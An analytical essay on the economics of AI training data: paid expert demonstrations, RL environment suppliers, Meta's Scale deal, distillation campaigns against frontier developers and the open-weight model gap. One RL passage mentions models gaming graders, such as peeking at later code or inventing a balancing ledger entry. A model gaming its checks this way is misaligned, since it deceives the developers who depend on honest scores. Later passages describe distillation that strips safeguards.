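The simplest thing to buy is a demonstration, a record of the steps an expert takes to do a task, which the model learns to imitate. Forethought gives the example of financial models, the spreadsheets bankers build to work out what a deal is worth. A developer may have plenty of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone made them.

OpenAI paid for this kind of work in Project Mercury. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported that more than 100 former investment bankers from firms including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were building such spreadsheets for $150 an hour. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took one test on financial statements and another on building a spreadsheet. OpenAI expected each contractor to write instructions for an AI and submit one finished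 spreadsheet a week. The bankers had to follow industry conventions, such as italicizing percentages, and fix whatever a reviewer objected to before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

If each spreadsheet took ten hours, a hundred bankers would have cost OpenAI about $150,000 a week, plus the fees of the outside companies that recruited them. OpenAI could learn from the bankers without having any banks as customers.

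Developers can also buy existing work. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, advertises ready-made datasets and a "data monetization" service on its website, presumably for companies that want to sell their old files.

### From an order to a training run

Barber and Denain, in a post for Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at frontier developers, smaller AI companies and start-ups that build RL environments. The post is detailed enough to trace an order from start to finish. Suppose a developer wants its agent to get better at month-end accounts.

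The supplier first builds the environment, in this case a working copy of an accounting program with invented invoices and bank statements. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. A researcher complained that many copies were too buggy to be useful.

Accountants then write the tasks. Each task has an instruction, such as "close the books for March", and a grader that scores the result. The grader may be a program that compares the agent's entries with the correct ones, or another AI model that follows an expert's scoring guide. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and one environment can hold hundreds of them.

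The supplier also has to check that a model can't get a passing grade without doing the task properly. Coding models have sometimes found the fix for a bug by looking at later versions of the same program. A bookkeeping agent might make the accounts balance by inventing an entry for the difference. A second accountant may do the task without seeing the answer, to confirm that the task is possible.

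During training, the model learns from the differences between its attempts at a task, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model gets right at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

An environment at $300,000 and 500 tasks at $1,000 each would cost a developer $800,000. Mechanize estimates that RL uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. At that rate, the computing power for all 500 tasks would cost $1.2 million, more than the environment and tasks themselves.

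### Suppliers, spending and pay

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier. About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that develop general AI models. In November Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

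| Supplier | Main products for AI developers | Reported customers |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Expert work, tests, RL environments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Surge AI | Expert judgments, RL environments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Scale AI | Expert work, model testing | OpenAI, Google |
| Mechanize | RL environments for coding | Anthropic |

The Surge customers in the table are partnerships the company has stated publicly, according to Sacra's *Competitors Bundling Environments and Labor*. Mechanize and Anthropic declined to comment on reports that they work together (TechBriefly, 2025). Smaller suppliers can also raise a lot of money. Snorkel AI, for example, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

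Developers rarely disclose what they spend. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investor Wing VC, described Anthropic as the largest single buyer but estimated that it spent tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments. It expected growth of three to five times into 2026, but even fivefold growth would keep that spending below $500 million. The estimate covers only some kinds of environment, though, and Anthropic may not have spent what it discussed.

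Pay varies widely. Mechanize offers software engineers salaries of up to $500,000 to build a small number of high-quality environments. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. At Project Mercury's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay for 2.7 million hours of work, or about 2,600 people working full time for six months. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Even if average pay is much lower than Project Mercury's rate, most of them can't be getting much work.

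### Selling to several developers

A supplier that sells the same tasks to several developers makes their training data more alike, even if one of them has far more users. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as an ordinary one. On a fixed budget, a developer that insisted on exclusive deals would get a fifth to a quarter as many tasks, so most developers have a reason to accept shared ones. Shared purchases lower the loop gain in the simple two-developer model, whereas an exclusive purchase gives the buyer a lead of its own.

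Suppliers also have reasons to seek more customers. Mercor sells to developers of open-weight models and plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor also expects companies outside the AI industry to train and test their own models, and has told investors that general model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. That is a forecast from a company raising money, but if roughly right, the same experts will be helping many more firms build specialised models.

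### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale had been working for several of Meta's competitors, and Storyboard18 reported that they worried Meta might now learn about their research priorities. A supplier can infer where a developer's agent is weak from what the developer orders, such as 500 month-end accounting tasks.

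Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within days of Meta's deal with Scale, Google was talking to other suppliers and planning to leave, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Days later OpenAI was ending the relationship, and Scale had done only a small fraction of OpenAI's data work (Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

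Google had paid Scale $150 million in 2024. That was 17 percent of Scale's revenue if the total was $870 million, as Verdict reports, but SemiAnalysis puts the total above $1.4 billion. Other suppliers were eager to take over the work. Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue, and Handshake said demand from the leading developers had tripled overnight, according to ARPU. In July Scale cut 200 employees, about 14 percent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive blamed earlier overhiring, according to OODA Loop.

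Some customers stayed with Scale or returned to it. When Scale cut dozens more jobs in December 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Google among the developers the affected team served. By then Scale was focusing on building AI systems for large companies and governments.

Meta couldn't cut its competitors off from expert data by buying into one supplier, because the experts could work for another. The deal didn't meet all of Meta's own needs either. A year later, Meta was assigning its own engineers to label data, and Stan (2026) called the reaction an open revolt in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*. Meta also collected data from its employees' work to train AI, but paused that programme after they objected and raised privacy concerns (IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026)).

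A shared supplier carries other risks for its customers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach in the spring. Developers that want to keep their plans private can build tasks themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing substantially more of this. Building tasks in-house also saves developers the supplier's margin, and those tasks don't reach their competitors.

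### What a larger budget buys

A new developer can afford to buy in this market. A researcher at a smaller AI company had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and many others cost a few million dollars a quarter. A newcomer building a bookkeeping agent, for example, could buy enough practice tasks to make it useful, then start learning from how its first customers use it.

A developer that spends ten times as much as a competitor can still buy ten times as many tasks at the same price. In the simple model, ten times as much data removes between about a fifth and a half of errors. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the interviewees said the hardest part of expanding was maintaining quality. Suppliers can find experts fairly easily, but they struggle to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't getting an AI to do it.

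The market for expert data favours rich developers, probably mainly because they can also pay for the training. A typical task costs more to train on than to buy, so a developer short of chips would get less out of the same purchase. Even $1 billion for environments is only about 5 percent of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

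Users still help a developer decide what to buy, as Cursor's users did. One researcher said people who design tasks need to know how customers use the tools.

Software makers can supply some of this knowledge. Salesforce and Slack know the unusual cases in their own products better than an outside supplier could, and an accounting software maker could offer developers a practice version of its program. The company could also refuse, much as Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

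### What hired experts can't provide

Project Mercury's bankers had a reviewer but no client. On real deals, El Chmouri writes, junior bankers are repeatedly asked to change their work, then to change the changes. A reviewer can spot a broken formula, but doesn't have to decide whether to buy a company based on the spreadsheet, and nobody learns a year later whether the purchase was a mistake. An invented month of accounts has the same weakness, because its answer key records what an accountant considered correct, not what an auditor or the tax authority later accepted.

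Suppliers could ask experts to play the customer, and developers are increasingly interested in tasks with several user exchanges. For example, an accountant could write a script in which the finance director rejects the agent's first report. But the script can include only objections the accountant thought of, and if Reed is right, some of what people want emerges only when they have a real product to choose.

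The skill of hired experts may also limit the quality of the data. Forethought argues that purchased demonstrations mostly capture skill that people already have, so the data becomes harder to improve once a model matches the best human experts. This would help followers catch up, since they could hire from the same pool of experts while the leader ran out of better examples. The limit is looser for RL tasks, because experts can often set and check problems that they can't solve themselves.

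The largest gap in the data developers can buy is knowledge specific to one company, which Patel thinks makes up more of most jobs than people realise. He also argued in December 2025 that buying practice tasks made sense only if developers expected their models to remain poor at learning on the job, since a model that learned as people do wouldn't need to practise using Excel beforehand. Mercor's revenue has grown quickly since then, so developers evidently still see a need for such tasks.

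Suppliers are now trying to get closer to real workplaces. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a specific company does it, and Mercor builds tests from its business customers' own workflows. Foody presents working for both businesses and AI developers as an advantage: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He doesn't explain what passes between the two sides. A company that forbids an AI developer to train on its records might also want to ask its testing supplier whether those records will be used for training.

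## Distillation: how rivals learn from a leader's answers

A developer has to sell its model's answers to earn money and collect data, but competitors could use those answers to train their own models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Suppose the leading bookkeeping agent has learned from a million corrections. A competitor with no customers could send it ten thousand invented invoices and train its own model to reproduce the entries the agent makes. The competitor would never see the corrections, but its model would learn some of what the agent had learned from them.

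A competitor can distill only what appears in the answers it receives. If the leader's agent has learned about the Polish vans only for one company, its answers about other companies' invoices won't reveal that knowledge. Copying therefore weakens the advantage the leader gets from pooled learning but leaves the advantage from private learning mostly intact.

### What a student model learns

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "asset" 80 percent and "expense" 19 percent for a van, the student learns that "expense" is a more understandable mistake than "salary". A competitor usually gets only the text of the answers, so its student learns to predict that text instead. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really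 matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that "synthetic data" is a better general term for what developers now do.

Distillation is cheap compared with hiring experts. A practice task from an expert usually costs hundreds of dollars or more. Claude Opus 4.7 costs about $4 per coding task, so records of 100,000 tasks would cost about $400,000. The teacher model can also do some of the experts' work, such as writing new tasks and scoring a student model's attempts at them.

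Distillation often copies a model unevenly. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can perform well and still differ substantially from its teacher, depending partly on the examples and the training method. Compressing a model can also change its social biases in ways that ordinary test scores don't reveal. Anthropic says that copies of its Claude models pick up general reasoning but not the safeguards. In its experiments, distillation helped a model with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is some evidence against Reed's doubt that practice at one task helps with others, though Anthropic gave no figures and has an interest in showing that copying is dangerous.

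### Hidden reasoning and long tasks

Copying a model is harder when competitors can't see the reasoning behind its answers. Several developers now hide most of their models' reasoning and show customers a summary. A competitor might see that an agent recorded a van as an asset, but not the earlier reasoning about whether the company had leased or bought it.

Long tasks are also harder to distill. An agent's tenth step depends on what the accounting program returned after the ninth, so the competitor needs a working copy of the program for its student model to practise in. And a record of one successful month-end close doesn't show the student how to recover from mistakes the teacher never made.

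Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found a partial way to learn from a teacher model whose reasoning is hidden. They collected records of almost 16,000 successful attempts at simulated retail customer-service tasks and about 2,000 at travel planning. During training, their small model attempted each task with the teacher's actions, or a summary of them, as a hint. Training then made it more likely to take the same successful steps without the hint. A penalty kept the model's behavior with the hint close to its behavior without it, so that it didn't come to rely on steps it could never have found alone.

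This worked better than the usual method, imitation followed by RL, even when the imitation used the teacher's full reasoning. The comparison was possible because the teacher was an open DeepSeek model whose reasoning anyone can read. But the tasks were short, and a program could score every attempt. Hiding the reasoning probably does more to protect a model's skill at a month of bookkeeping than its skill at answering shop customers, because a competitor can't check as easily whether its student model got the books right.

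### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which violated the company's terms and its restrictions on use in China. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

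Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names four more companies and gives much larger figures.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
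| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

An exchange is one request and its answer, so a long agent task may involve dozens. The counts are minimums, and Anthropic's estimates have changed quickly. In June it told two US senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either the campaign had grown very fast or Anthropic had previously missed much of it.

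Some of the companies apparently combined distillation with their own deployment data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. This would have given them realistic requests paired with better answers than their own models produced. A developer with a moderately popular product may therefore gain more from distillation than one with no users, which has to make up its own requests.

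Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from businesses that had logged other people's use of Claude. This is a more direct leak, because the competitor gets the leader's deployment data as well as its model's answers. It also limits what a contract can protect. If the company with the van reached Claude through one of these businesses, its ledgers could end up training another developer's model, even though Anthropic had promised not to train on them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily, but that the trade in conversations is harder to control.

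OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025 and has attributed some of it to DeepSeek, according to Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). Google published its own account of hostile distillation in 2026. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

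When the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported on Anthropic's June letter, Alibaba had not answered the newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He said that distillation was common in the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". China's government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

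### How much the copying helped

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributed to China's AI industry. The number of exchanges shows how much effort went into distillation, but nobody outside the companies knows how much worse their models would have been without distillation.

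The dates in the agencies' account also conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions of V3, but they can't have contributed to the original R1, which made the company famous when it appeared in January 2025.

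DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account look small for a frontier developer. If an agent task takes 20 exchanges, they would cover 7,500 tasks, fewer than half as many as Penaloza and colleagues collected for their simulated shop. They could still have been useful, because DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers from DeepSeek's own model, and a good grader is valuable in RL. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent skills from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, which is easier to believe for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges than for DeepSeek's 150,000.

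The technology blog Interconnected expects that losing access to American models would be a "temporary setback" for some Chinese developers. It predicts that independent companies would suffer most, because large ones have valuable data of their own, such as ByteDance's video and Xiaomi's device records. It also predicts that a Chinese data industry would grow if demand for training data remained, as suppliers like Mercor did in the United States.

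### What developers have done about it

Anthropic now looks for patterns that suggest copying, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill. It tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can ban them together, and it shares what it learns with other developers and cloud companies. Claude shows only a summary of its reasoning, and Fable 5.1 has further protection against attempts to expose the rest. Some users must prove their identity to keep their accounts.

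The American agencies recommend similar detection and sharing. They also suggest that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. But an honest customer, such as an accounting software maker testing an agent on thousands of similar invoices, might look like a copier and get worse answers without knowing it. Hidden reasoning also makes an agent's work harder to check, because an accountant who wants to know why the agent made an entry can see only a summary.

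The surest way to protect a model from distillation is not to sell it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public, but it also can't learn from public use of the model. A leader that withholds a model for fear of copying gives up some of the data that is supposed to keep it ahead. The risk of distillation therefore limits what a leader gains from deployment data, even when its defences prevent all copying.

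In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert (2026) objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it blurs a standard training method with fraud and abuse of access. He argues that this confusion has led to bills in Congress, an executive order and committee inquiries directed at American companies that build on Chinese models. Such rules could make it harder for firms to train their own models, as Cursor did using Kimi K2.5.

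### How far behind open-weight models are

If leaks of every kind are large, open-weight models, which anyone can download, should stay close to the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass that score, five months earlier.

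The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Date of estimate | What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

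Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap in general capability as widening slightly. The average gap grew from about 7 to 8 points on the index, but the margin of error on a single model's score spans about 11 points, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues called the previous two months a breakout for open models. They wrote that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work. Dborin based the prediction in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* on the trend in another index. On that date, open-weight models were still some months behind the frontier.

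A year earlier, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reached a more pessimistic conclusion using WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, no open model had matched that model on the benchmark, although R1 had seemed to nearly catch up on better-known tests.

These results are easier to reconcile if open models are closest to the leading models on tasks that many developers train for and further behind on unfamiliar ones. A customer who wants ordinary code may hardly notice the difference, while a test that few developers have prepared for will show a larger one. Some hosting companies also run open models badly enough to lower their scores. Comparisons of released models leave out those that the leading developers keep to themselves.

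The larger gap in cyber skills may partly reflect developers' defences. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the safeguards and turned to models it considered less protected. Epoch AI still ranks GLM 5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. But Epoch measured the general gap five months before the cyber gap, so the difference between the two may have other causes.

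Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind in general capability since late 2025, and further behind in some specialised skills. The gap shows no clear sign of closing permanently or growing steadily.

### Whether a small gap means dispersal

A short lag helps the company with the van. If the best models have largely mastered bookkeeping, an open-weight model four months behind may do it just as well. The company could then keep its corrections and still have an agent close to the frontier.

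But a gap of a few months doesn't show that the leader's data has leaked. Chinese developers have capable researchers, their own customers and a lot of chips, though fewer than their American competitors. They also publish their models, so they learn from one another without copying Claude or GPT. Better defences against distillation will barely widen the gap if these developers' own work explains most of the short lag, but if distillation does, a leader that managed to stop the copying could pull away quickly.

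The timing of the campaigns doesn't settle whether copying helped open models. Anthropic's counts rose from 16 million exchanges to nearly 200 million during 2026, and the best-known improvement in open models came that summer, which fits the view that it did. But the gap had been no wider in October 2025, before most of the copying Anthropic has counted.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. If the leaders began improving twice as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the average gap on Epoch's index would grow from eight points to roughly 16.

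A follower that relies on the leader's answers will also find it hard to take the lead, since it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. In the simple model of two developers, leakage could stop a lead from growing but never put the follower ahead. To pass the leader, a follower has to add something beyond the leader's answers, for example by combining skills from several teachers, as the American agencies say Chinese companies try to do, or by training further with RL on its own tasks.

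The largest advances are harder to get through distillation. In an April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of computing power, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It saw no reason to expect developers with fewer chips to make such discoveries faster, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Distillation may therefore spread older capabilities widely while a few companies continue to make the largest advances.

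### The complaint about a double standard

Developers trained their models on other people's books, code and websites, mostly without asking, and they now forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the February accusations, noted that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had used.

Anthropic replies that distillation is legitimate in itself and that developers routinely use it on their own models. It objects to secret, large-scale copying through fraudulent accounts, especially when the copies lack the original's safeguards. In June 2025, two judges in California found that training on books was fair use, though one of them said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic's settlement with authors concerned pirated copies.

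The argument about fraud is strong against a company that used thousands of false accounts, but it doesn't apply to a customer like Land O'Lakes, which pays for answers under its own name and might want to train a small model on them. The argument about safeguards is weak when the model only does bookkeeping. The remaining reason for the ban is commercial. As *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains, a competitor could reproduce a model's abilities without paying to develop them. Authors and publishers make much the same complaint about AI developers.

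The ban also means that an American start-up can train its model on answers from a Chinese model but not on answers from Claude or GPT. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines used answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling, which the licence from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, allowed. If Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot are right, Thinking Machines may have legally acquired through Kimi some of the abilities that Moonshot had taken from Claude.
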